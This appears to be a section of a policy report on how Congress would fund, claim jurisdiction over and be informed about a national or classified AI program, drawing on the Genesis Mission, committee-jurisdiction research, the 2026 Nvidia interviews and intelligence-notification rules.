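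Appropriators also limit how far an agency can depart from its budget during the year. An agency needs permission in law to move money between accounts, which is called a transfer. Appropriations acts restrict moving money within an account, which is called reprogramming. H.R. 9022 would forbid the Corps to start or end a project through reprogramming. Recent Energy Department appropriations acts have required 30 days' notice before the department changes a program's funding by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less.

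Some bills go further and require committee approval. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development* (2026), a draft bill, would require the Secretary of Transportation to obtain "reprogramming approval" from both Appropriations Committees before using certain powers. Such a requirement is legally doubtful. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't control executive decisions by the vote of a single chamber, and presidents have since treated these requirements as requests for notice. Agencies usually seek approval anyway, because the same subcommittee will decide their budget the following year.

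Secret programs get their instructions in a classified annex, a separate document with the tables and directions that would otherwise appear in a public report. Members read it in a secure room. Like a report, an annex is not law unless the act adopts it. The public sees only traces of this spending. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that the Senate's draft increase for military space launches includes $2.1 billion for a "classified adjustment." H.R. 9022 has a $1.17 billion Energy Department account for "other defense activities," some of which are classified. A secret AI project at a nuclear weapons laboratory could draw on an account like that, and an outsider reading the bill would see the account's total but not learn that the project existed.

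### Which subcommittees would pay

The Appropriations subcommittees divide the government differently from the authorizing committees. The Energy and Water Development subcommittees fund the whole Energy Department, including its nuclear weapons agency. Moving an AI program from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos would therefore bring in the Armed Services Committees as authorizers, but the same subcommittees would still fund it.

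If the Commerce Department led the program, the Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittees would fund both of its main AI offices, NIST and the export control bureau, though different authorizing committees oversee them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also covers the White House science office, NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The Financial Services and General Government subcommittees fund the National Security Council's staff and most of the rest of the White House.

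The Defense subcommittees fund the Pentagon and the NSA. They also handle most intelligence money, including the budgets of the CIA and the DNI's office, because Congress has long kept the intelligence budget secret by placing it inside the defense bill. The DNI publishes the total for the National Intelligence Program but not its parts. Smaller amounts go through other bills, such as the one that funds the Justice Department and the FBI. The Senate voted in 2004 to create a separate Appropriations subcommittee for intelligence but never set it up. The same appropriators would therefore fund an AI program at both the CIA and the Pentagon, and they would spend most of their time on ships, aircraft and military pay.

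Eight authorizing committees oversee the agencies of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders, but only two subcommittees in each chamber fund them: Defense for Clayton and Michael, and Financial Services and General Government for Ferguson and Kupor. Either pair of House and Senate subcommittees could make part of an agency's budget depend on Congress receiving the Force's report. The Financial Services bill has also long prohibited agencies from pooling money to finance an interagency board or council unless a statute specifically allows it. Because the Force has no statute, it probably could not have a shared budget without Congress's consent.

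### Money without a law of its own

A federal program needs legal authority for what it does, but not necessarily a statute that names it. Congress gives most departments broad powers and then appropriates large sums for using them. For example, H.R. 9022 would give the Energy Department $8.525 billion for science, to be spent on "carrying out the purposes of" the 1977 law that created the department. A Secretary could use some of that money to start an AI program, within the limits on reprogramming.

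House Rule XXI generally prohibits appropriations for purposes that no law has authorized. However, a member has to raise a point of order to enforce the rule, and the House usually waives such objections when it sets the terms of debate. Once a spending bill becomes law, the agency can spend the money. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee recommended $200 million for fiscal year 2027 for the Appalachian Regional Commission, which funds development in poorer counties. The commission's authorizing statute was due to expire on 1 October 2026, the first day of that fiscal year.

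The rule is stricter for intelligence spending, which the National Security Act requires Congress to authorize specifically. But the annual defense appropriations act normally declares that the money it provides meets this requirement until Congress passes an intelligence authorization act. Appropriators can therefore supply both the money and the legal permission for a secret program, much as a few appropriators financed the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

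### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI platform for scientific research, shows how far a program can get on this basis. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. The mission appears to have no authorizing statute of its own. It relies on the order, the department's general powers and older research laws. One of those laws, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, set up an AI research program at the department and authorized funding for it only through fiscal year 2025.

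A later president could revoke the order in a day. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Gil called the mission "a decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". The article mentions no authorizing law, and it is unclear whether either chamber has an authorizing bill that is likely to pass.

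For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee the mission. It proposed using unspent funds from the 2021 infrastructure law, which Congress had provided for other purposes, instead of new money. The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's report neither mentions nor funds the office.

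The committee's own bill would move $2.675 billion of infrastructure money to nuclear reactor projects, so the committee did not object to reusing that money in general. It did not oppose the mission either, and gave the department's main computing research program $1.175 billion, $70 million more than the administration requested. In *Fleischmann Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 9022*, Chuck Fleischmann, the subcommittee's chair in 2026, counted support for the mission within the $8.5 billion for the Office of Science but gave no separate figure for it.

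The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November. According to FedScoop, the committee also declined the $1.2 billion and recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three Energy Department offices. The House version would leave the department more freedom than the Senate's to decide how much of its science budget went to the mission. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reported that Gil denied his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. A ceiling could help appropriators check this, but they would still have to agree with the department on what counts as Genesis-related, which is unclear for much ordinary scientific computing.

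Most of the money is outside the Energy Department. On 22 July 2026 the administration announced that other agencies had joined the Genesis Mission and that combined commitments exceeded $5 billion. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) counted 20 agencies, while MeriTalk reported more than 15. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion the next year. The NSF announced more than $400 million for test beds and $100 million for datasets. These figures total about $2 billion, and neither outlet broke down the rest by agency or gave a single period for the $5 billion.

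Nine of the twelve Appropriations subcommittees in each chamber fund at least one agency in the mission, based on MeriTalk's partial list of participants.

| Subcommittee | Agencies in the mission | Examples of work announced |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and Water Development | Energy Department, including the nuclear weapons agency | The shared computing platform |
| Defense | Defense Department | Faster design and testing of weapons components |
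| Commerce, Justice, Science | NSF, NASA, NIST | Test beds and datasets, from the NSF |
| Labor, Health and Human Services, Education | Health and Human Services | Causes of chronic disease |
| Interior, Environment | Interior, Environmental Protection Agency | Data on minerals and water; chronic disease |
| Transportation, Housing and Urban Development | Transportation | Models for designing infrastructure |
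| Military Construction, Veterans Affairs | Veterans Affairs | Health and genomic records for predicting disease |
| Agriculture | Agriculture | None described |
| Homeland Security | Homeland Security | None described |

Some of the mission's resources do not go through these subcommittees. Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop. Congress can also provide money through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority. The authorizing committees write most of a reconciliation bill. The 2025 bill gave the nuclear weapons agency $115 million for AI, available through fiscal year 2029.

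The Pentagon wants to use reconciliation on a much larger scale. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes a request for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about nine times the whole Genesis commitment. House appropriators called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Beyond protecting their own role, they had a practical reason to object, because multiyear funding removes the yearly chance to change a program. The request has little chance of passing in this form. Defense Daily reported that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Defense subcommittee, considered Congress "out of time" for reconciliation in 2026, and Republicans lose both chambers on 3 January.

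### The December deadline

None of the twelve appropriations bills for fiscal year 2027 had become law by 30 November 2026. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Agencies are operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely keeps them at the previous year's funding levels. It expires at midnight on 11 December, and Congress had not replaced it as of 3 December.

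Another stopgap spending bill looked most likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, who expected one lasting "until sometime in February or March". The White House had sent Congress a list of exceptions to include in a stopgap through 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the list included missile defense, submarines and a Moon program, but did not mention Genesis.

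A new continuing resolution would keep the mission going at roughly its 2026 level. These resolutions normally prohibit new projects, so some agencies that joined in July might have to wait to start theirs. If Congress passes nothing, funding will lapse on 12 December, for the third time in 2026. The national laboratories could probably continue for a while, because the Energy Department's science money normally remains available until spent. Agencies that rely on one-year money would have to stop sooner.

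Postponing the decision would also change who makes it. In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), Akin expects Democrats Senator Patty Murray of Washington and Representative Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut to chair the Appropriations Committees from January. They could keep the Senate's ceiling, drop it or add conditions, but a final bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

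### Do appropriators see the whole program?

Appropriators are arguably the only people in Congress whose decisions reach every agency in a program like Genesis. The full committee in each chamber approves all twelve appropriations bills and decides how much each subcommittee has to spend. Unlike most authorizing committees, it also revisits every agency every year. Congress tends to pass the bills in large packages, so one provision can bind the whole government, as the ban on pooled funding does.

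The subcommittees still do most of the work, and each has its own chair, staff and spending limit. The Senate's draft Energy and Water bill would limit the Energy Department's Genesis work to $467.8 million. The Pentagon's planned contribution for the same year is nearly three times that, and a different subcommittee would consider it. Agencies can pay the national laboratories to do work for them, so defense money might expand a laboratory project that the Energy and Water subcommittee had tried to limit, unless the ceiling also covered money from other departments. The subcommittees also weigh AI against unrelated programs. Genesis competes for money with dams and nuclear cleanup in the Energy and Water bill, and the Veterans Affairs part competes with hospitals and barracks in another bill.

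The Genesis record fits the second account better. The full committees could see the entire program, but nothing published indicates that either has asked for a budget covering all the agencies. The request would be modest, since a 2003 law on nanotechnology research, which also spans many agencies, requires an annual report showing what each spends. Appropriators could order the same for Genesis in the final 2027 package. For a classified program, they could put the figures in a classified annex, though several subcommittees would then need members and staff with the right clearances to compare their shares.

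Even with a complete table, appropriators would have more power to stop an activity than to keep one going. They can refuse money for an office, as they did with the $1.2 billion, and the department has few lawful ways around the refusal. Making a reluctant administration spend money is harder. The Trump administration has used "pocket rescissions", asking Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before Congress responds. Murray and DeLauro consider these illegal, and Akin expects them to seek limits in the final bills. Without such limits, a subcommittee that funded a safety team inside a national AI program could not be sure the program would hire anyone.

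## How do committees win or lose jurisdiction over a new technology?

Appropriators have a claim on any program that spends public money. An authorizing committee has to show that a subject belongs to it, and a new technology often fits several committees' subjects about equally well. The best-known account of how committees settle these claims is *Turf Wars* (1997), by the political scientist David C. King. King used interviews, case studies and quantitative evidence to argue that jurisdictions change all the time, as members compete for new subjects and parliamentarians rule on individual bills. Most earlier political scientists believed jurisdictions changed only during major reforms.

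### Written rules and precedents

*The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (King 1994) distinguishes two sources of jurisdiction. Statutory jurisdiction is the list of subjects in a chamber's written rules. Common law jurisdiction comes from past referrals, much as judge-made law comes from past rulings.

When a member introduces a bill on a subject that the rules do not mention, the parliamentarian must still refer it within 24 hours, and chooses the committee whose existing subjects are closest to the bulk of the bill. That referral becomes a precedent for later bills on the same subject, and the committee can cite it when asking for a bill on a slightly more distant subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*, the committee's advantage grows if the bill becomes law, because the House presumes that later amendments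 to that law belong to the committee that originated it.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 began as a House Foreign Affairs Committee bill, so a House bill that amends it to restrict AI chips would normally go to that committee, even if the sponsors care mostly about AI.

Members who understand the system word their bills to connect a new subject to one their committee already has. Some committees employ staff, known as "border cops", to watch for rivals' bills and for new subjects to claim. King found that committees rarely take established subjects from one another because the rules protect existing claims, so they mostly fight over subjects no committee owns yet. Early decisions matter a lot. "If you lose with the parliamentarians, you've lost forever," a former committee staff director told him.

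Drafting a bill to steer it to a particular committee can also affect policy. *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* (de Figueiredo, 2011) models disputes over jurisdiction and examines bills on Internet intellectual property from the 1999–2000 Congress. In the model, members sometimes propose a policy they like less because it will send the bill to their own committee. Fights over jurisdiction also tend to produce more moderate laws. An AI bill's wording may therefore be a poor guide to what its sponsor thinks would work best.

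### What the House Commerce Committee gained

King tested his theory on the House Commerce Committee, now called Energy and Commerce, from 1947 to 1990. He sorted 2,534 hearings into 221 topics and decided whether the committee's written jurisdiction covered each one, counting unclear cases as covered. To measure change over time, he used only hearings on bills and counted the printed pages on each topic.

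Just after Congress reorganized its committees in 1946, more than 90 percent of the committee's hearing activity was on subjects in its written jurisdiction. By 1974 more than a third was on other subjects. That share peaked at 54 percent in 1971, when the committee held long hearings on air pollution, recycling, cigarette labels and car safety. Over the whole period the committee received bills on 133 subjects that extended its jurisdiction, or about three a year. In 110 cases, the new subject came up alongside one the committee already had.

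The committee gained jurisdiction over health policy through a series of these small steps. In the 1790s, because it handled shipping, it received bills on navigation safety and then on quarantine at seaports. In 1798 Congress created a hospital service for seaports, which later treated victims of steamboat explosions and then of yellow fever and cholera. By 1900 the committee handled health legislation generally, though the House did not write this into its rules until 1946.

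King concluded that formal reforms mostly record changes that have already happened. In 1980 a House select committee proposed a new energy committee, which would have taken energy from Commerce and two other committees. John Dingell, who had run Commerce's energy subcommittee since 1975, led the opposition. Commerce had approved the bill creating the Energy Department in 1977, and in the year before the reform it devoted more than 18 percent of its hearing activity to energy subjects that the rules did not yet give it. The House rejected the new committee and wrote those subjects into Commerce's jurisdiction. Energy and Commerce's present claim to jurisdiction over the "general management" of the Energy Department dates from this fight.

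The study covers only the Commerce Committee, which King chose because it had the most expansionist reputation in the House. It shows that a committee can gain a great deal through precedent, but a typical committee probably gains less. The chair may matter less than the subjects a committee starts with, since Commerce expanded about as fast under Oren Harris, whom some contemporaries thought unaggressive, as it did under Dingell in the 1980s.

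*Intended Consequences* (Adler and Wilkerson, 2008) challenged the view that informal disputes explain nearly all changes in jurisdiction, citing changes the House has made through formal reform. Events after King's study support that challenge. *House Report 106-1047* lists "securities and exchanges" among the Commerce Committee's subjects in 1999–2000. In January 2001 the House moved that subject, along with insurance, to a new Financial Services Committee. Commerce had won its claim to insurance through referrals, the method King described, and lost it in a single vote on the rules. A House majority could reassign jurisdiction over AI in the same way.

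### Hearings without a bill

King's data leave out hearings that considered no bill, since only referrals set binding precedents. Committees have much more freedom to hold these hearings, because they don't need a referral first. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner 1995) proposed that ambitious chairs use such hearings to claim new subjects and to push rival committees into acting.

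One study analyzed every committee hearing from 1945 to 1986 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, and drew on interviews with committee staff. The committees holding hearings on these subjects changed considerably over time, with or without a bill under consideration. Hearings without a bill were particularly important for redefining an issue and for moving into another committee's subject. Tobacco policy, for example, looks like a farming matter if the witnesses are growers and a health matter if they are doctors. A committee that held hearings on AI and hospitals could similarly make its claim to a later bill look natural, though the parliamentarian would still decide where to refer the bill.

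Committees with broad jurisdictions are better placed to win jurisdiction over a new technology, according to *Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate, 2006), which examined congressional attention to biotechnology over 30 years. These committees were more active on biotechnology than those with narrow jurisdictions. The size of the effect varied a lot, even within one policy area, and Sheingate attributed this variation to how well an issue fits the committees that might take it up.

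Biotechnology is a closer comparison to AI than smoking or pesticides, because it too is used in many industries. By Sheingate's reasoning, House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce should be the most active on AI as a commercial technology. The pattern might not hold for a secret or military program, where a broad committee might not get the information it needs for a useful hearing.

### Where the AI bills went

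Three bills from 2025 and 2026 give a small test of these ideas because each would have a federal official or department evaluate or control advanced AI.

| Bill | Official or department in charge | Committees |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), House | An under secretary | Energy and Commerce; also Science, Space, and Technology |
| AI Kill Switch Act, House | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
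| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Senate | Energy | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |

The two House referrals fit King's account. The FRONTIER Act echoes Energy and Commerce's written jurisdiction, which is the kind of drafting King described, and Energy and Commerce became the primary committee. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) describes developers giving assessment reports to an "Under Secretary". If this is the under secretary of commerce who directs NIST, it would help explain why the bill also went to the Science Committee, which oversees NIST.

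House Rule X gives a few committees jurisdiction over the management of whole departments, so a bill can go to one of them because of the department it names. Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill put its testing program in the Energy Department, so a House version would probably have gone to Energy and Commerce, which oversees that department's management, as well as to Science. If the sponsors had put the program in the Department of Homeland Security, the Homeland Security Committee would have had a strong claim.

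The choice of department matters less in the Senate. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill relied on the Energy Department but went only to the Commerce Committee, probably because the parliamentarian treated it as a technology bill. A bill mostly about the national laboratories, with AI testing as one of their tasks, might have gone to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee.

A House committee can gain little from winning a share of a bill. In the Congress of 1983–84, the House passed about 7 percent of measures sent to several committees at once and nearly 17 percent of those sent to one. King's possible reasons are that bills covering many subjects attract more opponents and that parliamentarians may share out bills that have no chance anyway. One parliamentarian told him there was "no harm in giving everyone a piece of the action". The House now names a primary committee for each bill, so the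 old figures may not apply exactly. But a bill like the 2026 American Leadership in AI Act, which went to seven committees, probably sets a weaker precedent for each of them than a bill that goes to one.

The FRONTIER Act will be an early test of how much its 2026 committee referral binds the next Congress. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, was rewriting it in November, possibly without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state AI laws that are less strict.

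Under King's theory, the parliamentarian would send the new bill to Energy and Commerce again unless its main subject changed. But adding criminal penalties would also give Judiciary a claim, and adding an emergency role for the Department of Homeland Security would give the Homeland Security Committee one. Trahan, who serves on Energy and Commerce, therefore has a reason to avoid both, even if they would strengthen the law.

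A committee's best claim to jurisdiction comes from writing a law that passed. No committee has that claim over the companies that build frontier AI, because Congress has not enacted a statute regulating them. The committee whose bill becomes that statute will be presumed to have jurisdiction over later amendments to it. This may be one reason some incoming chairs lobbied in November 2026 against a separate AI committee. A House chairman quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* said that "nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs".

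### The nuclear weapons agency in 1999

Reorganizing an agency can also move power between committees without a rules change or a referral dispute. Congress did this in 1999 when it created the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semi-autonomous agency that now runs Los Alamos and the other weapons laboratories.

Reports that China had obtained secret information about American warheads had led to several investigations of security at the laboratories. A presidential advisory board under Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, concluded in June 1999 that the Energy Department could not reform itself. It recommended moving the weapons work into a semi-autonomous or completely independent agency. Congress chose the semi-autonomous option in that year's NDAA, which President Clinton signed on 5 October. The Secretary of Energy could now direct the agency's staff only through its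 administrator, and other officials in the department could not direct them at all.

The House Commerce Committee kept its written jurisdiction after Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration in 1999. House Report 106-1047, which covers that Congress, still lists "general management of the Department of Energy" under the committee. But the department's central offices for safety, environment and security, which the committee oversaw, could no longer give orders to the weapons laboratories. The law that set up the agency was also part of the defense bill, and the Armed Services Committees already had jurisdiction over military uses of nuclear energy, so they had a strong claim to any later amendment.

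Dingell, by then the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opposed the arrangement mainly because he feared the laboratories would escape outside checks on health, safety and the environment. The argument served his committee's interests, but it also had merit, since the laboratories had a long record of contamination and the offices losing authority were the ones that policed it. Clinton also had objections. He signed the bill but told his Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, to perform the new administrator's duties himself, which undid much of the separation until a separate administrator took office in mid-2000.

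Congress could create a semi-autonomous AI agency inside the Energy Department in the same way. Its staff might work in the same buildings as before, but civilian safety officials could lose the power to direct them, and Armed Services would have helped write the law. But the NDAA does not automatically transfer a subject to Armed Services. Foreign Affairs kept its jurisdiction over export controls when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of a defense bill. When a chair lets another committee's bill include a provision from the chair's own jurisdiction, the two chairs commonly exchange letters stating that neither has given up a claim. Armed Services benefited from the 1999 law partly because it already had jurisdiction over nuclear weapons. House Science could more easily defend its jurisdiction over a civilian AI laboratory.

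### The Nvidia interviews

Committees also compete over who questions a witness, as they did over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. U.S. officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, and Megaspeed faced allegations that it had helped restricted Nvidia chips reach China. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied its board.

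The House Foreign Affairs Committee, Intelligence Committee and select committee on China planned to interview Jensen Huang together on 1 December. Republicans then dropped Intelligence from that interview and from one the next day with Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. International Business Times Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026) gives the official reasons. A Republican spokesperson for the Intelligence Committee said the other two committees would cover unclassified matters, to make good use of the witnesses' limited time, and Intelligence would hold a separate classified session. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chair in 2026, said classified material could otherwise spill into an unclassified interview. He also said the three committees were still cooperating.

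Democrats disputed this. Jim Himes, the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, said excluding the committee could delay "getting to the truth". Solender and Curi (2026), in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*, reported that Democrats had no part in the decision. A Democratic spokesperson added that Crawford had not yet formally requested a classified interview with either man. No interview date had appeared by 30 November.

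Crawford's concern was real, because a member who has read secret reports can reveal something by the way he phrases a question. But the rules on classified information did not require this solution. Committees routinely hold an unclassified session and then a classified one, and the three committees could have done so with Huang on the same day. Classification gave the chair a respectable reason to exclude his own committee, but because the request is missing, it is harder to tell whether that was the main reason.

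The arrangement probably affected what the interview could establish. Only the chairs and senior Democrats of the two remaining committees were due to ask questions. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Huang answered under oath for nearly 12 hours, and Brian Mast, then the Foreign Affairs chair, said the phrases he heard most were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Huang also said in prepared remarks that the government had never given him a "defensive briefing", a warning that a foreign intelligence service might be targeting him. A committee with access to FBI and intelligence files could check such a claim. Hendrix and Jackson record that Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had argued a week earlier that Congress should question the FBI before it brought in Huang.

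Foreign Affairs had useful information of its own because it oversees export controls. On 19 November Mast released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. These records helped the committee ask about legal sales. Smuggling is harder to investigate with licensing records, since smugglers do not apply for licenses. The Intelligence Committee might have known more about smuggling.

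The dispute spread beyond those three committees. On 24 November the senior Democrats on Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs, Judiciary, and Oversight wrote jointly to Trump, asking what he had known about the relationship. Jurisdiction was simpler in the Senate because its Banking Committee covers export controls. Banking scheduled a public hearing with Huang for 3 December, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reported that the committee would also subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

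Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, plans public hearings once his party takes control in January. Himes has said the Intelligence Committee will pursue the chip questions "next year and beyond". Both men are in line to chair their committees, so they may have to agree on who questions Huang next.

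## Who in Congress would be told about a classified AI program?

Most members of Congress might never learn that a classified AI program existed. By contrast, Rick Crawford and Jim Himes could fight over who questioned Nvidia's chief executive because the whole House knew about the issue. The number of members told about a classified program would depend on the legal category the executive branch put it in, and could be more than 150 or as few as four.

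Members of Congress don't need security clearances because their office entitles them to see classified information, but agencies still decide which members need to know a particular secret. Committee staff do need clearances, and for the most sensitive programs an agency must also approve each aide individually. The agency can therefore leave a senator without staff help when questioning its experts.

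### The intelligence committees

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including major operations that agencies are still planning. According to PolicyRisk's summary, an agency does not need the committees' approval before starting an operation, and the president must promptly report any illegal activity to them.

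The two committees have about 40 members between them. Cleared staff normally attend their briefings and read the documents afterwards. The members can hold closed hearings, request records and write restrictions into the annual intelligence bill or its classified annex.

Members of Congress who are told about a classified program can't simply tell the public. The Senate resolution of 1976 lets the Intelligence Committee vote to release classified information, but if the president objects, the decision goes to the full Senate. A member who acts alone has some protection, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause prevents prosecution for legislative acts. Senator Mike Gravel used it in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. His colleagues could still have disciplined him, and an agency can respond to a disclosure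 by telling Congress less in the future.

### The Gang of Eight

Congress created a narrower kind of notice in 1980. President Carter had tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees beforehand, and the mission failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) reports that Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

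The president must approve each covert action, meaning a secret effort to influence conditions abroad, in a written decision called a finding. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, he normally reports the finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts. If he determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" require it, he may report only to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the four party leaders of the two chambers and the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. He can also include other congressional leaders.

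The law does not mention staff. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service complained that members at these briefings could not take notes, consult their own lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues.

The eight have no veto. Senator Howard Baker got a provision into the 1980 legislation making that clear. They can object to the president in person or try to limit the funding, since the CIA usually pays for the start of a covert action from a contingency fund that Congress refills every year. But to persuade their committees not to refill the fund completely, they would probably have to tell those committees something about the operation.

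A president can also act without telling anyone in Congress in advance, but he must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he waited. President Reagan approved arms sales to Iran in January 1986 and told the CIA not to notify Congress, which learned of them from the press that November. Congress tightened the law in 1991 but left "timely" undefined.

### The Gang of Four

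Agencies brief an even smaller group on sensitive intelligence work that is not covert action, mostly programs that collect information. They tell only the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees, usually orally. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) found no basis for this practice in statute or in either committee's rules. The custom is older than the committees, and their leaders have generally accepted it.

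Agencies defend withholding information from the committees by citing a clause in the National Security Act. It requires them to inform the committees only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". In 1980 Congress said it expected agencies to withhold information on that ground only in "extremely rare circumstances".

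In an earlier edition of the same report, *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*, Cumming (2010) noted that the committees' staff directors attended such briefings "at times, but not always". Silvestre Reyes, a former chair of House Intelligence, said that under President George W. Bush he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to them. "We were at a huge disadvantage", he said, because the administration and the agencies "called the shots".

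The leaders may have more freedom to share what they hear than they use. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute stops them from telling the rest of their committees. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* concluded that Congress might be able to widen these briefings without changing the law. In the late 1970s, Bayh and his Republican counterpart, Barry Goldwater, shared some secrets with their committee and kept others to themselves. Leaders who do this risk being told less, though, because the agency decides what to say at the next briefing.

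### Special access programs

A special access program is a classified program with access rules stricter than those of its classification level. Stealth aircraft are the standard example. Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Defense Department to notify the "defense committees", which are the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of each chamber and the Defense subcommittees of Appropriations. The department must then wait 30 days before starting the program. The notice formally goes to more than 150 members, but only the members and aides to whom the Pentagon grants access learn the details.

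The section also calls for yearly reports on each program's cost and milestones. CustomsMobile's *Special access programs*, a copy of the law checked in August 2026, still includes that duty, but according to a note in the official edition, the requirement ended on 31 December 2021. Unless Congress has since restored it elsewhere, the duties that clearly survive in section 119 are to give notice before a program starts and before its classification changes.

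The Secretary of Defense can further limit reporting on individual programs by finding that the usual report would "adversely affect the national security". For each of these waived programs, he must still give the information, with his reasons, to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee and subcommittee. That makes 12 seats, and fewer people if one member holds two of them. The list does not include the party leaders or the leaders of the intelligence committees, who make up the Gang of Eight, so the two groups could have no members in common.

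The Secretary can waive the reports but not the 30-day notice. Read literally, the law still requires him to tell the defense committees that a waived program is about to begin, but it does not specify how much he must tell them. The rule is looser for the nuclear weapons agency, whose administrator can also waive the waiting period, according to OpenJurist's *Congressional oversight of special access programs*.

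The Pentagon can also restrict access through alternative compensatory control measures, which add handling rules without creating a special access program. The law on these measures, as published on GovInfo, has similar provisions for notice and waivers. According to PolicyRisk's summary of another provision, the Secretary of Defense and the DNI cannot shut those committees out of any classified program that was open to them when the defense bill for fiscal year 2022 became law, or out of later programs under their jurisdiction.

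| Type of notice | Members who receive it | Staff | Source of the rule | What a member can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full intelligence committees | About 40 | Cleared staff normally attend | National Security Act | Hold closed hearings, request records, restrict funds |
| Gang of Eight | 8, plus any leaders the president adds | Usually none | 50 U.S.C. 3093, for covert action | Object to the president; press for less money |
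| Gang of Four | 4 | Sometimes the staff directors | Custom | Object; possibly tell the committee |
| Special access program | Defense committees, over 150 on paper | Aides whom the Pentagon admits | 10 U.S.C. 119 | Object during the 30-day wait; restrict funds |
| Waived program | Up to 12 | Few or none | 10 U.S.C. 119 | Object; restrict funds without telling most colleagues why |

### Which rule would cover building an AI system?

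The Gang of Eight would not necessarily be told about a secret AI program. The statute on notifying them applies to covert action, which it defines as activity meant to "influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" while hiding the government's role. Training a model in Tennessee does not meet that definition, however powerful the model is. The definition also excludes traditional military activities and activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. A Pentagon or nuclear laboratory program to build AI would much more naturally be a special access program, and the officials running it could ask for a waiver.

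Using the model could be covert action even though building it was not. If the CIA secretly used an AI system to sabotage a foreign laboratory's training run, the president would need a finding, and he could limit notice of it to the Gang of Eight. The finding would have to include whether a third party outside the government would take part, which would matter if a private AI company ran the system. If the military carried out the same sabotage, it might not count as covert action, because Congress decided in 2018 that clandestine military cyber operations are traditional military activities. Congress does require the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of sensitive ones within 48 hours.

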